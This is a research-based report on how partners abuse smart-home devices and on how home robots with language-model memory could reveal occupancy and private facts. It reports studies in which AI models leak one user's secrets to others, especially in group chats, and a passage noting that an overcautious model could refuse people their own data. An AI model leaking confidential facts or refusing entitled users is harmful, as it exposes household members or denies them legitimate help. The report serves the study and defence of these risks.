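Survivors who were sure of what was happening often could not prove it, and most participants described such a case. One survivor's partner was almost certainly changing her thermostat remotely, but the thermostat showed no record of who had done it. The Ring doorbell logged live viewing, but the partner could delete the entries before the survivor got home. Clearer logs would help with the thermostat, but the doorbell's logs would help only if the person watching could not delete them.

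A search that finds nothing is not much comfort either. When a mechanic finds no tracker under a car, the owner may reasonably think that the mechanic missed it or that the abuser is using another method. An advocate said that clients in this position often still felt watched.

### Why living together left few options

The researchers identified 21 barriers to dealing with this abuse. Six make it hard to detect, two involving known devices and four involving hidden ones. Five concern changes to the devices, four concern outside help, three limit the advice advocates can give, and two are legal. The remaining barrier affects everything a survivor might try, because abuse through devices rarely happens alone. A woman looking for somewhere to live and fighting for custody may not have time to learn how to reset a router.

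Survivors still living with an abuser had the fewest options. A survivor who unplugs a camera, changes the Wi-Fi password or removes a user may trigger an alert, and the abuser can see when he gets home that the camera is off. He can then turn it back on or buy another, and he may become more violent. One survivor kept the devices because the partner would have replaced them, which the family could not easily afford. Some survivors therefore left everything as it was and were careful what they said near the microphones.

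Changing a device's settings at the right moment can still help. One survivor turned off the home alarm's notifications when leaving so that the partner would be slower to notice. The same change a month earlier might have given the plan away, so general advice to secure every device can be dangerous. Leonie Tanczer of University College London, who studies abuse through smart devices, told VICE that harm can escalate when an abuser realises that somebody has changed a password.

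Getting rid of the devices has other drawbacks. A survivor may need the lights to feel safe, or may want to keep the information stored on a device. The survivor may not even have the right to remove it. The survivor with the Ring doorbell learned that the divorce court would decide who owned the smart light bulbs, although the partner no longer lived there.

Outside help was uneven. A police officer told the same survivor, "You probably know more about this than I do." Advocates had little training in smart devices and often had only one phone call to give advice. Many never found out whether it worked.

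Courts could sometimes help survivors when abusers controlled home devices. One abuser had locked his partner out of her own thermostat, and the judge at a restraining order hearing asked him for the code. In another case, a man who was barred from the family home listened to recordings from its Alexa speaker and used the account to send deliveries there. The authorities charged him with further breaches of his bail. But participants said that a restraining order can make an abuser leave the house without explicitly requiring him to give up control of the devices in it. About half also said that many forms of this abuse are not illegal in themselves, particularly when abusers use devices they own. The researchers didn't have the legal expertise to check these claims, so the claims are better evidence of what advocates encounter than of what American law allows.

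### Four patterns from the web

Interviews reach only people who have sought or offered help. For *Abuse Vectors*, Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues looked for cases online instead. They ran 25,000 Google searches in October 2021, using phrases such as "spy on wife using camera", and collected 70,399 different web pages. A computer program discarded 44,113 as probably irrelevant. The researchers examined 320 of the rest by hand, including posts on Reddit and Quora, and found that 162 were about using smart devices to spy on or harass someone.

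The researchers identified 32 types of device, seven of them made for covert spying. The other 25 included doorbells, door locks, vehicles and household appliances. The list shows the range of the problem but not how often people use each device, because the search terms were about spying and the pages included advice for would-be spies as well as survivors' accounts. The page that came up most often, in 923 searches, recommended gadgets for catching a cheating spouse.

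The researchers then divided the abuse into four patterns, which they call vectors. In covert spying, the abuser hides a device such as a spy camera or an audio recorder, so the survivor needs a way to find it. In unauthorised access, the abuser gets into a device without permission, so the maker needs better checks on who can use it. In repurposing, the abuser uses a device with an innocent function to spy on or harass someone. An abuser who reads a garage door's log to learn when his wife came home seems to fit here.

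The researchers consider the last pattern, intended use, potentially the hardest to prevent. In these cases the device's normal function already lets someone spy or harass. An owner who sends an EBO Max around the house to see who is there is using it as Enabot advertises, so the company has no flaw to fix.

After a separation, the line between unauthorised access and intended use is not always clear. In one case the researchers cite, a man got into his ex-boyfriend's Ring doorbell, spied on him and rang the bell in the middle of the night. If the two men had once shared the account, his login might still have been valid after the relationship ended.

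### The tablet on the kitchen wall

Ross Cairns, an electronics expert, lived with his wife and two daughters in Hale, near Manchester. A tablet on the kitchen wall controlled the home's alarm, heating, lights and entertainment through a system called ELAN, and a phone app gave remote access to the system. According to VICE, Cairns administered the system, while his wife mostly used it to control the lights.

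The couple separated in 2016, and he moved to his mother's home, a five-minute drive away. In August 2017 he came back to fix a fish tank and, while there, read messages on his wife's phone that she had sent to a man she had dated. She later told her mother in the kitchen that she no longer loved her husband, and soon afterwards he repeated the conversation to her. Like many of the survivors in the interviews, she had evidence that he had been listening before she knew how he did it.

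The wife switched off the tablet's camera and asked an engineer to change the password, but the system recorded more remote connections on 14 and 15 October. A spokesman for ELAN thought the engineer had probably changed only the password for the security system, and not the one for the administrator account that overrode it. He saw no sign of a breach. *Jealous husband used smart device to snoop on his wife* (Pascu, 2018) relays a Telegraph report that the spying lasted from August to November and covered her conversations and her activity around the house.

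In May 2018 a court convicted Cairns of stalking and harassment. VICE reports that he admitted using the app to eavesdrop, but also that he told the court he used it only to control the lights and the television's volume. An appeal court later quashed the stalking conviction but upheld the harassment conviction. He was under a three-year ban on contacting his wife. He had also broken into her accounts on the dating app Bumble, posted an intimate picture and sent explicit messages, so the harassment conviction may not have depended on the tablet.

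Neil White, who prosecuted the case, said that shared internet addresses can make such offences difficult to prove. If a couple use the same connection, a login record doesn't show which of them logged in. The same app can also dim the lights and open a microphone, so a login doesn't show that a defendant opened the microphone unless the log records which function he used.

### The vacuum in the weekend flat

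On 18 August 2026, the Taoyuan District Court in Taiwan convicted a husband of unlawfully filming his wife through a robot vacuum, according to *Man Wins $16,000 Proving Wife's Affair* (Alston, 2026). He had been looking for evidence that she was unfaithful, and the reports do not describe a wider pattern of abuse. But he used the same method that survivors describe, looking inside a home through an app he already had while he was elsewhere.

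de Ruyter, in *Husband uses robot vacuum to catch wife cheating then goes to jail*, reports that he connected to the robot from his parents' home, where the couple lived. He was apparently trying to turn on its sound and opened the live camera instead. It showed his wife with another man, and he recorded them undressing and walking around naked.

The husband first used the recordings to sue for damages. A civil judgment from the same court, dated 29 November 2024, is almost certainly from his case, because the stranger's toothbrush that made him suspicious, the NT$2 million he claimed and the NT$500,000 he won all match the news reports. According to the judgment, the flat belonged to the wife, and the couple had spent weekends there. She told him on 25 November 2023 that she had changed the code on the front door, but did not ask him to disconnect from the vacuum until 28 December. The images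 carried no dates, but he dated them to 1, 23 and 24 December. If he was right, he filmed her after she had changed the door code but before she asked him to disconnect.

The wife and the other man argued that the court should exclude the recordings because her husband had invaded her privacy. The judge disagreed and described the intrusion as very slight. She had known about the vacuum and agreed to it, the camera was part of the robot and only faced forwards, and the app cut off the video after a while unless the viewer reconnected. The judge also reasoned that she could have removed the robot or switched off its camera.

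That last argument is less persuasive because people don't usually think of a vacuum as a way for someone to look into the room. About half of the participants in the American interviews said that people stop noticing home devices, so survivors may not suspect them. The time limit on the video also gave little protection, since the husband only had to tap again.

The criminal court was stricter. Alston and de Ruyter both report that it found marriage does not override a spouse's right to privacy, and the husband could not rely on the civil court's acceptance of the footage. The two decisions are compatible because the civil judge had to decide whether the recordings could serve as evidence, while the criminal court had to decide whether he had committed a crime by making them.

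Reports differ on how the husband with the vacuum was punished. Alston and Ahn (2026) say he received five months in prison and a fine of NT$150,000, or about $5,000. De Ruyter says he had to pay his wife roughly that amount. But the Russian outlet Life.ru reports that the court allowed him to pay a fine instead of serving the sentence, so he may never have gone to jail, despite the headlines. That would also explain the NT$150,000. In an unrelated case, Taiwan's High Court sentenced a man to five months for filming his wife in the bathroom, but allowed him to avoid prison by paying NT$1,000 for each day of the sentence, which comes to NT$150,000 for 150 days.

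### Bugs in clocks and wall sockets

Survivors know that an ordinary shared device is there, though they may not know that someone is using it to watch them. If the device is a hidden bug, they don't know there is anything to unplug. The difference also matters in court, because a doorbell camera has an innocent explanation and a microphone inside a wall socket does not.

Darren Querns, from Scotland, hid four listening devices in the wall sockets of his partner's home, according to The Independent's *Jealous boyfriend who bugged his partner’s home facing jail*. She had begun to suspect he was listening to her private conversations, and police found the devices in a search. Scotland's prosecution service, COPFS, reports that a judge sentenced him to 27 months. Officers also found similar SIM cards at his home. If the bugs sent sound over a mobile network, they would not have appeared on her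 router.

The Courier, a Scottish newspaper, reports that Scott Ennis gave his wife a digital alarm clock for the bedside and set it up himself. It contained a camera that streamed live video of their bedroom, which she discovered when she noticed an unfamiliar device on the Wi-Fi. He had also recorded her work conversations with a hidden microphone, tracked her movements by phone and had an employee follow her, in a campaign that lasted more than four years. A shared robot would not stand out on the Wi-Fi in the same way, because everyone in the home would expect to see it there.

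In Northern Ireland, Shaun Dougan attached a tracker to his wife's car and put a covert camera in her home during a two-month stalking campaign. The Irish Times (2025) reports that he was initially sentenced to eight months in prison. After an appeal hearing that included a psychiatric report, a judge replaced the prison sentence with two years' probation and 100 hours of community service.

| Abuser | Device | Did the other person know of it? | What he could learn |
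|---|---|---|---|
| Ross Cairns | Control tablet in the kitchen | Yes | Conversations and activity at home |
| Husband in Taiwan | Robot vacuum | Yes | Who was in the flat, including a visitor |
| Man barred from the family home, in the American interviews | Alexa speaker | Presumably | What the speaker had recorded |
| Darren Querns | Microphones in wall sockets | No | Conversations |
| Scott Ennis | Camera in a clock, microphone, phone tracking | She knew of the clock but not its camera | Activity in the bedroom, conversations and movements |
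| Shaun Dougan | Covert camera and car tracker | No | Activity at home and movements |

The ordinary devices revealed much the same information as the bugs, except for movements outside the home. A roaming companion robot with a microphone could therefore give an abuser most of the information that Querns and Ennis had to get by hiding equipment.

### Why the abuse is hard to count

These cases cannot show how common the abuse is. Many survivors never report it to the authorities, and *Abuse Vectors* searched the web for cases because it found no database of incidents. Stephenson and colleagues believed that abuse through smart devices was still less common than other abuse through technology. They had trouble finding participants, but they also point out that many survivors cannot prove the abuse is happening.

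Figures from support services have a different problem, which is that they often count all kinds of technology together. VICE reports that by January 2019 the British charity Refuge had recorded more than 2,500 people who sought its help and described abuse through technology. That total could include a husband who read his wife's texts as well as one who watched her through a doorbell. Tanczer said at the time that Britain collected little data on the subject. The standard checklist for assessing a victim's risk had only one question that referred even indirectly to technology, and a caseworker who did not ask about devices might never hear of them.

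A survey of the general public would not rely on people who seek help, but it would still depend on what respondents know. Suppose, using invented figures, that partners use home devices to spy on 4 in every 100 people, that only one of the four has noticed, and that three of the other 96 wrongly suspect it. Four people in 100 would then answer yes, which matches the true number, but three of them would be mistaken and three of the real victims would have answered no.

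A survey's results would also depend on its wording. Stephenson and colleagues count car trackers and smart vehicles together with cameras and thermostats, which makes sense for understanding abuse but not for estimating the risk from devices in the home. A survey would have to ask about each type of device separately, and about how the respondent found out.

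## What does a language model with memory add to the risk?

The abusers in the interviews had to watch a camera, scroll through a garage door's log or listen to recordings. A language model can do that work for anyone able to ask it a question, including a worried daughter, a controlling husband or a burglar with a stolen password. Its memory can also hold things that a garage door's log doesn't, such as what somebody said about their plans for next week.

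### From a remark to an answer

Memory systems differ, but a typical one works in four steps. First, it turns speech into text. For Alexa, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, a recording of each request goes to the company's cloud, where software transcribes it. Second, a language model picks out facts that seem worth keeping, so a long complaint about the rota becomes "works nights on Fridays". Third, the software adds each fact to a profile of the person it describes. Fourth, when somebody asks a question, the software passes any relevant facts it finds to the language model, which writes the answer.

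Many systems search stored facts by meaning rather than by exact wording. They convert each fact into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a question about childcare can retrieve a fact about a nursery.

Products also differ in how much they save without being told to. Ask Home, the assistant in Google's home app, saves a fact only when a user requests or confirms it, except during setup, according to Google's *Learn more about Ask Home*. Alexa+, the language-model version of Alexa, asks users questions to get to know them better, according to Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+*. Energize Lab's software built Eiliko's profiles by analysing conversations.

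When a language model extracts a fact from conversation to store in memory, it can make a remark sound more certain than it was. "We might go to my sister's on Saturday if the car's fixed" can easily become "visiting sister on Saturday", and that entry will remain even if the car isn't fixed.

### An invented family's week

In this invented example, Marta, a nurse, lives with her seven-year-old son Ben and has a tabletop robot in the kitchen. In the first week of June, the robot's software stores these facts, among many others.

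| Day | Remark | Stored fact |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June | Marta: "I'm on earlies all month, seven till three." | Marta works from 7 a.m. to 3 p.m. in June |
| Tuesday | Ben: "Mum gets me at half past three." | Marta collects Ben at 3:30 p.m. |
| Wednesday | Marta: "At least I've got Thursdays off." | Marta doesn't work on Thursdays |
| Saturday | Ben: "We're flying to Portugal on the 20th, and Gran's coming!" | Trip to Portugal starts on 20 June; grandmother is going |
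| Sunday | Marta: "Remind me to get a two-week fish feeder." | Reminder: buy a two-week fish feeder |

Somebody then asks, "When will the house be empty this month?" A capable model could answer that it is probably empty from before 7 a.m. until after 3:30 p.m. every weekday except Thursday, and that the family will be in Portugal from 20 June, probably for two weeks.

Nobody told the robot how long the trip would last, but the model could guess from the fish feeder. It could also infer that Ben's grandmother, an obvious person to check on the house, will be away. A keyword search for "holiday", "away" or "empty" would have missed all five remarks.

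A person could reach the same conclusions from the raw transcripts. If the family's conversations that week ran to 6,000 words, reading them at 200 words a minute would take half an hour. That wouldn't deter a former partner interested in only one household. A thief with transcripts from 1,000 homes would need 500 hours, and a language model could save nearly all of that time. It would also help a visitor left alone in the kitchen for two minutes, who could ask the question aloud but wouldn't have time to read the transcripts.

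The answer could still be wrong. Marta may have a lodger who works nights, sleeps all day and never speaks to the robot.

### Who was in which room

A robot with a camera can also build a memory from what it sees. The software saves selected images with the time and the robot's position on its map, and an AI model describes each image in words. If someone has registered photographs of the people in the building, the software can add names, so that an entry links a person to a room and a time.

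The robot maker AgiBot tested such a system, called LIFE, on 24 hours of video that one of its robots recorded in an office building in October 2026. According to *Learning to Live* (2026), a small model first picked out moments when something new seemed to be happening. A larger model described 256 short stretches of video, and the system kept 1,296 still images.

AgiBot's researchers then asked LIFE six questions about the day. Asked whether anyone had visited the office after two in the morning, LIFE found a brief visitor at about 6:56. Asked when the lunch break ended, it first estimated two o'clock, then checked the saved images and changed its answer to about ten to two.

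The researchers also gave the same questions to a coding agent, an AI system that can write and run its own programs. It used the same language model but worked from the raw video, the registration photographs and the robot's recorded positions. The agent scored 24 points out of 30 and LIFE scored 29.5, but both got full marks on the questions about the early visitor and the end of lunch. The agent lost points on several identity questions because it found the right person or activity but did not match the face to a name. It also took 961.5 seconds per answer, while LIFE took 80.6.

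In this test, memory mainly added names and speed, and raw video was enough to show when people were there. The times don't include building the memory. Six questions about one day in one office also can't show how well the system would work in a home.

*Enter the Mind Palace* (2025), another robotics paper, divides a robot's memories into periods such as "Tuesday Afternoon" and includes sample questions about where children have left their toys over the past few days. One of its sample answers, from a virtual warehouse, is "There were no workers on Tuesday." A burglar could use a similar answer about a house to learn which day it had been empty.

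Written summaries may be less useful than the sightings they summarize. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated households in which a robot had to find objects after one resident fell ill and stayed at home. Every time the robot observed a room, it recorded the objects there and the names of any residents. The table shows how often the robot went to the right room first with each kind of memory, over 2,480 questions in ten households.

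| What the robot could use | Right room first |
|---|---|
| Past sightings and a language model's notes | 85.6% |
| Past sightings and a language model, without notes | 85.2% |
| A simple list of rooms, most recent first, with no language model | 82.1% |
| A language model's notes only (two versions) | 77.0% and 76.0% |

The differences among the first three were too small to be reliable. A language model therefore added little once the robot had a list of sightings. The simulation produced that list automatically, but in a real home, software would first have to produce it from video.

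The notes also rarely recorded that someone was at home, the fact that would matter most to a burglar. A week after the resident recovered, 426 notes still placed objects in rooms where they had been during the illness. Only twelve recorded that somebody was at home, and none recorded that anyone had been sick. The raw sightings would have shown a named person at home day after day, and they took up less than 75 kilobytes a day, or about 27 megabytes a year.

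### What people reveal without saying it

Conversations contain a lot of personal information even before a model infers anything. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found personal information in 34.5 per cent of 1.24 million messages from the ChatGPT histories of users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan.

The researchers then removed messages in which people explicitly described themselves and asked Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, to infer three attributes of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. The weighted F1 score, which averages the scores for each group according to its size, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. The first 5 per cent of a person's history contained most of the evidence for country and gender.

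Many of the errors followed stereotypes. The model misidentified half of the women as men, partly because it associated technical subjects with men. It did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over, so it would have been little use to an intruder looking for older people. However, the maker of a robot like ElliQ already has the user's date of birth.

Even one conversation can reveal several personal details. For *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) generated 240 support chats in which a language model played the user. Each simulated user had a profile based on a US health survey and instructions to treat personal details as private. From a single chat, a separate model could recover 33 to 41 per cent of a profile's 21 attributes, which included age, occupation and region. Its first guess was right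 76.5 per cent of the time.

The simulated users disclosed about as much as people in real counselling transcripts. But a language model playing a middle-aged builder may rely on the same stereotypes another model uses to recognise one, so accuracy could be lower with real people.

*GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers users' attributes from their online posts and works much like a robot's memory. The system extracts facts and relationships from each post, links them to their source and answers questions from the resulting network. It inferred eight attributes of synthetic users, including income, occupation and relationship status, with 86.7 per cent success. For 208 real Reddit users, it inferred age and sex with 84.6 per cent success.

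Giving the model a person's whole history worked better, with success rates of 88.7 and 92.1 per cent, but it failed for seven Reddit users whose histories were too long. As in AgiBot's test, organising the records mainly helped the model handle the amount of material. For the Reddit users, GraphProfiler typically relied on about 3 per cent of the posts, so a few revealing remarks can matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. Khan and colleagues used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models may do better.

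None of these experiments tested whether a model could predict when a home would be empty. Occupation may suggest working hours, and relationship status may suggest that someone lives alone, but Marta's remark about early shifts is much better evidence than either.

Inference may matter more for finding the home when a leaked record has no street address. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles or conversations. The agent identified the people behind them with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. Knowing someone's name makes their address much easier to find.

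### Asking a camera about Tuesday

Google and Amazon already sell AI search for fixed home cameras. Google's *Gemini for Home* suggests that parents ask, "What time did the kids get home?" The software can search days of recordings for the answer. According to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*, the software also captions recorded events, produces an evening summary called Home Brief and finds events in which the camera detected a particular familiar face.

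These camera features are available in 20 countries and require the more expensive Google Home Premium plan, which Android Authority says is $20 a month and includes a 60-day history of events. Droid Life (2026) reports that in June, Google began letting users in all supported markets request the summary or search live video by voice. Parts of the service are still unreliable. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that in November, Google was fixing missing event thumbnails and failed live streams on older Nest cameras.

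Google's help page for Ask Home gives this example of a fact a user might save: "I work from the office on Tuesdays and Thursdays from 9am to 6pm." The user can then ask whether any packages arrived while they were at work that week. This is a sensible use, but the saved sentence is also a direct record of when the user is away from home. Asking "What do you remember?" brings up the saved information.

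Alexa+ comes with a Prime membership and costs other customers $19.99 a month, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Amazon Makes Alexa+ Free for All Prime Members, Expands Access for Non-Members*. For customers with a Ring subscription, Alexa+ can summarise what their Ring cameras detected. Amazon's *Use Camera Event Summaries with Alexa+* suggests asking, "Was there any activity around my house on Tuesday?" Ring's app also has its own search, which Ring (2026) says can cover up to 180 days of footage.

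Ring's search is less flexible than Google's. Ring's *Getting started with Video Search* warns that a search may find nothing if the user types a question or looks for a specific person. Searching works better with descriptions such as "red truck in my backyard".

The table shows who can use each feature.

| Feature | Who can ask |
|---|---|
| Google's camera search in the app | Adult administrators of the home |
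| Google's camera search by voice | People whose voices the system recognises, or also guests and children if a household manager allows it |
| Alexa+ notes | Anyone using a supported device logged into the account |
| Alexa+ camera summaries | Someone using any supported Alexa device, once the owner has set up the feature |
| Ring's video search | The owner, and presumably all shared users, since they can open the event history |

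Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes its voice rule, and Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+* describes the rule for Alexa+ notes. Amazon's *Set Up Smart Home Camera Features with Alexa+* covers the camera summaries. According to Ring's *Managing permissions for users*, even shared users with the lowest permission level, "Limited", can open the event history.

Amazon advises families to register shared Alexa+ devices under one primary account. A babysitter or a former partner collecting the children could therefore ask the kitchen speaker, without a password, what Alexa remembers about Tuesday night.

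Amazon announced a new form of encryption that gives Ring temporary access to a video's keys for AI features and then deletes Ring's copy of the keys. The encryption began reaching customers in September and will eventually be the default. It should make it harder for an employee to browse bedroom recordings, as one did in 2017, but a controlling partner who is the owner or a trusted shared user keeps the keys.

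### Do people confide more in a robot?

There is strong evidence that people confide in conversational software. Users told Eiliko about death and loneliness, and Zaman and Garimella found personal information in about a third of messages to a chatbot with no body. Amazon says users have twice as many conversations with Alexa+ as with the older Alexa (Republic World, 2026). That means more transcripts, though many of the extra conversations may be about everyday matters such as recipes.

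It is less clear that a robot's body makes people say more. *Is it always watching?* (Bell, Kwesi and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that people disclose more to chatbots they see as more humanlike. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites similar findings and adds that persuasive language can have the same effect. For their own study, Bell and colleagues interviewed 19 Americans about an imagined robot, and most of them had not been familiar with such robots before.

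In *Testing Reachy Mini*, Geerling (2026) describes letting his children talk to a small desktop robot connected to OpenAI's service. His daughter told it her name within seconds, and was soon naming her siblings and pointing them out so that the robot could aim its camera at them. Geerling stopped the app and told the children to treat the robot like a stranger, after which they tried to confuse it about who was speaking. One family's experience can't show that children would have told a smart speaker less, but his daughter couldn't have shown her siblings to a speaker without a camera.

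### Longer records, faster searches and more rooms

Products on sale already keep some facts for longer than the recordings they might come from. Google keeps event history for 30 or 60 days, depending on the plan, but if a user asks Ask Home to remember working hours, it keeps them until the user tells it to forget them. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* describes an option to delete voice recordings automatically after 3 or 18 months. Ring (2025) says it removes an unnamed visitor's face profile if the camera does not see that person again within the customer's storage period of 30 to 180 days.

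Some robots need long records to become more useful. *EBO Max review* (Fatmi, 2026) describes a robot that learns more the longer someone uses it. But a longer memory increases some risks more than others. A burglar may have no use for last year's shift pattern, while a year-old remark about a new relationship could still enrage a former partner.

Of the ways a language model with memory could add to the risk, easier search has the best support. Google and Amazon sell it, Azdoufal used it on Eiliko's database, and AgiBot's researchers measured how much time it saved. There is no known case of somebody using AI search of a home device to commit a burglary or stalk a person, so both risks remain inferences. Stalking requires only a small inference, because abusers already search the same records by hand.

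It is uncertain whether a robot's ability to move between rooms helps someone predict when a home will be empty. A robot that divides its time equally among six rooms sees each for only a sixth of the day. It can easily miss someone leaving, whereas a doorbell camera films almost every departure by the front door. The added danger to privacy inside the home is clearer. The EBO Max does patrol homes, but the extra harm from its patrols is still inferred.

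### When somebody rewrites the memory

Azdoufal's test on Eiliko showed that an outsider can rewrite the memory of a product that people can buy, but there is no report of anyone doing this to a family that had not agreed to a test.

People can change some memories without hacking. According to Amazon's help page on notes, a user can ask Alexa for a son's shoe size and then tell it to change the size to 7. Anyone using a device on the account can access the notes, so presumably a partner or a guest could change them too. A wrong pickup time could leave a child waiting outside a school, and an abuser could alter a note and then insist that the survivor had forgotten what it used to say.

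Survivors in the American interviews struggled to prove that a partner had changed the thermostat. Proving that a partner had put a false memory in the robot could be harder, because people misremember things and language models make mistakes. Unless the software recorded who changed a fact and when, the survivor would have nothing to show a court.

### What phones and cameras already know

A sceptic could accept all this and still doubt that the robot matters much. Marta's phone probably holds her shift times, flight details and location, and a camera over the front door would show when she leaves. In the Leipzig experiment, the phone was the most revealing device in the flat.

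Other digital records can also reveal personal traits, sometimes better than chat histories do. Zaman and Garimella compared the ChatGPT histories of 212 Indian users with the same people's Google searches and YouTube activity. Searches were better evidence of religion and income, while conversations were better evidence of age, education and voting preference. AI can also look for patterns in daily life without a robot. Amazon says Bee, its small recording device, offers "Daily Insights" about relationships and themes that recur over several weeks.

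The objection is persuasive for an adult who lives alone and already has a phone, a doorbell camera and an AI assistant. A thief with access to all of those accounts would learn little more from a robot, except perhaps which room the jewellery is kept in.

It is weaker for a family. Marta's phone has a passcode and mostly records Marta. Ben is seven and may not have a phone, but he talks to the robot every day after school, and the robot may answer anyone who walks into the kitchen.

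## Will a robot tell one person what it learned about another?

Suppose Marta tells the robot in the kitchen on Thursday morning that she is seeing a solicitor at two. That afternoon, Ben's father, Paul, comes to collect him and asks the robot where she is. To respond well, the robot's software has to determine whether Paul is talking to the robot or to Ben, whose voice it is, who provided the information, and whether Marta would want Paul to have it. The robot answers aloud, so it also matters who else is in the room.

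*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train most language models on conversations with a single user. When several people talk to such a model, the software usually combines their words as if they came from one user, with a name before each remark.

The number of judgements a robot has to make also grows quickly with the number of facts and people. *MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) notes that every private fact has to be suitable for every person who hears it. In a household of four with 200 stored facts, each about one resident, every fact could be shared with three other residents, which makes 600 possible judgements. Each regular visitor adds 200 more.

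Before software can make any of those judgements, it has to work out who is being spoken to, and it can get this wrong. For *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026) wrote a program to generate 40 conversations, each between two invented people who share a virtual room with an AI assistant. One of the three models they tested, Nemotron 3, responded to 62 per cent of the remarks that one person had clearly addressed to the other. The other two models almost never did this. But when the wording was ambiguous and the speaker wasn't facing the intended listener, these two models followed the direction of the speaker's head at least 85 per cent of the time. A robot that did the same might answer a question that Paul asked Ben while looking at the robot.

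### Who may know what

Under contextual integrity, a theory Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. Whether a fact is appropriate to share depends on the roles of the people involved, their relationship and the purpose of sharing it. For example, Marta's shift times can properly go to the grandmother who looks after Ben, but not to a courier at the door.

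The theory does not determine what the norms are when a household disagrees about them. A controlling husband may sincerely believe that his wife's movements are his business, while she has asked the robot to remind her of an appointment so that she can keep it off the family calendar.

Researchers mostly avoid this difficulty by testing clear cases. *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to judge which facts belonged in which messages. The model played people with strict, moderate and relaxed attitudes to privacy, and the researchers counted only the facts on which all three agreed. The results therefore leave out the harder disputes that families have.

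### Asking a shared assistant about someone else

The experiment by Al-Ratrout and colleagues comes closest to Paul's question. Each invented person had eight traits. Four came up in conversation, and the other four appeared only in a written profile. At 120 points, one person asked the assistant about the other. When the assistant had only the questioner's profile, 3.3 per cent of Qwen3.6's answers and 1.4 per cent of Mistral Small 3.2's included one of the other person's unmentioned traits. When it had both profiles, the rates rose to 45.3 and 25.9 per cent.

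In one conversation, Xenia asked how Astrid liked to spend her time. Qwen replied that Astrid worked long hours on a farm and watched television, neither of which Astrid had mentioned. The claim about her working hours is occupancy data. However, many of the traits were harmless. The researchers had also not told the models to keep anything confidential, so the figures show what these models do by default.

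Mireshghallah and colleagues tested whether models put stored facts into the wrong messages. They created ten fictional people with an average of 147 facts each, then asked eight models to write to recipients such as a doctor, a landlord or a financial adviser. High blood pressure, for example, belonged in the message to the doctor but not in the one to the adviser. Over five attempts at every message, GPT-5 revealed 25 per cent of the sensitive facts at least once where they did not belong, compared with 15 per cent for GPT-4o and 69 per cent for Qwen-3 32B.

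These are worst-case figures, and a single reply is much less likely to contain a given fact. But someone who lives with a robot can keep asking. If the chance that a reply reveals a fact is *p*, and the replies are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* replies reveals it is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 5 per cent per reply, the chance is 23 per cent after five questions and 64 per cent after twenty.

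AI models seem more likely to leak private information in group conversations. Ruzzetti and colleagues gave seven models private notes about an employee and had them answer on that person's behalf in 562 invented workplace chats. With no privacy instructions, GPT-5.5 leaked private details in 49 per cent of chats and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 per cent. In a separate comparison, they specified who should not receive the information, and GPT-5.5 leaked it in 14 per cent of one-to-one conversations and 27 per cent of group conversations. Six of the seven models leaked more in groups.

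Smaller models generally leaked more, with Qwen3 8B at 69 per cent. Running a small model on the robot reduces the data sent to the maker's servers, but that model may be more likely to reveal one resident's secrets to another.

A model can also reveal something that nobody said outright, as it could with Marta's fish feeder. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, built a test called MemJoin in which a sensitive fact can be worked out only by combining several conversations. One conversation might give the date of an appointment, another a booking code, and a third might reveal that the code stands for a counselling programme at a named clinic. The model then has to do an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list.

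With each of six memory systems, a small Qwen model stated the full sensitive fact in at least two of three attempts in 6 to 14 per cent of the 288 cases, despite an instruction not to volunteer private facts that the task didn't need. When it had the complete conversations, the rate was 23 per cent. A filter that checks each remark as the robot stores it would miss these cases, because every remark is harmless by itself.

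### Do newer models keep secrets better?

Language models improved rapidly on ConfAIde, an earlier text-only test. *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?* (Mireshghallah, 2025) reports that GPT-3.5 leaked confidential information in 95 per cent of scenarios involving several people, and GPT-4 in 22 per cent. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* (Shen, Li and Li, 2025) reports that GPT-5 and Gemini models can complete ConfAIde without leaking any secrets.

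Newer models are also good at following explicit rules. In a test from the 2026 study by Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 26 models guarded confidential workplace data that only certain users were allowed to see, while other users tried to persuade them to break the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 77 out of 100 for privacy and its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, scored 91. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9.

However, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 60 for helping the people who were entitled to the data. A home robot that behaved this way might refuse to tell Marta her own shift times. The openly available GLM-5.3 scored 98 for privacy and 93 for usefulness, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. Some models protect privacy less well as conversations get longer. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of questions to 91 by the tenth.

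Families rarely tell a robot who may know what, so it usually has to infer the rules. GPT-5 leaked more than GPT-4o in the CIMemories test, and GPT-5.5 had a leak rate of 49 per cent in the workplace chats. These results suggest that newer models are less dependable when they have to infer the rules. However, GPT-5 also included more of the facts that its messages needed, 57 per cent against GPT-4o's 44 per cent, so GPT-4o may have leaked less partly because it said less.

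Further training can also undo a model's ability to keep information private. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model tuned for helpfulness may share sensitive memories where they are irrelevant. A robot maker that tunes a model to be warm and forthcoming should therefore retest it.

### Hidden presents and pill bottles

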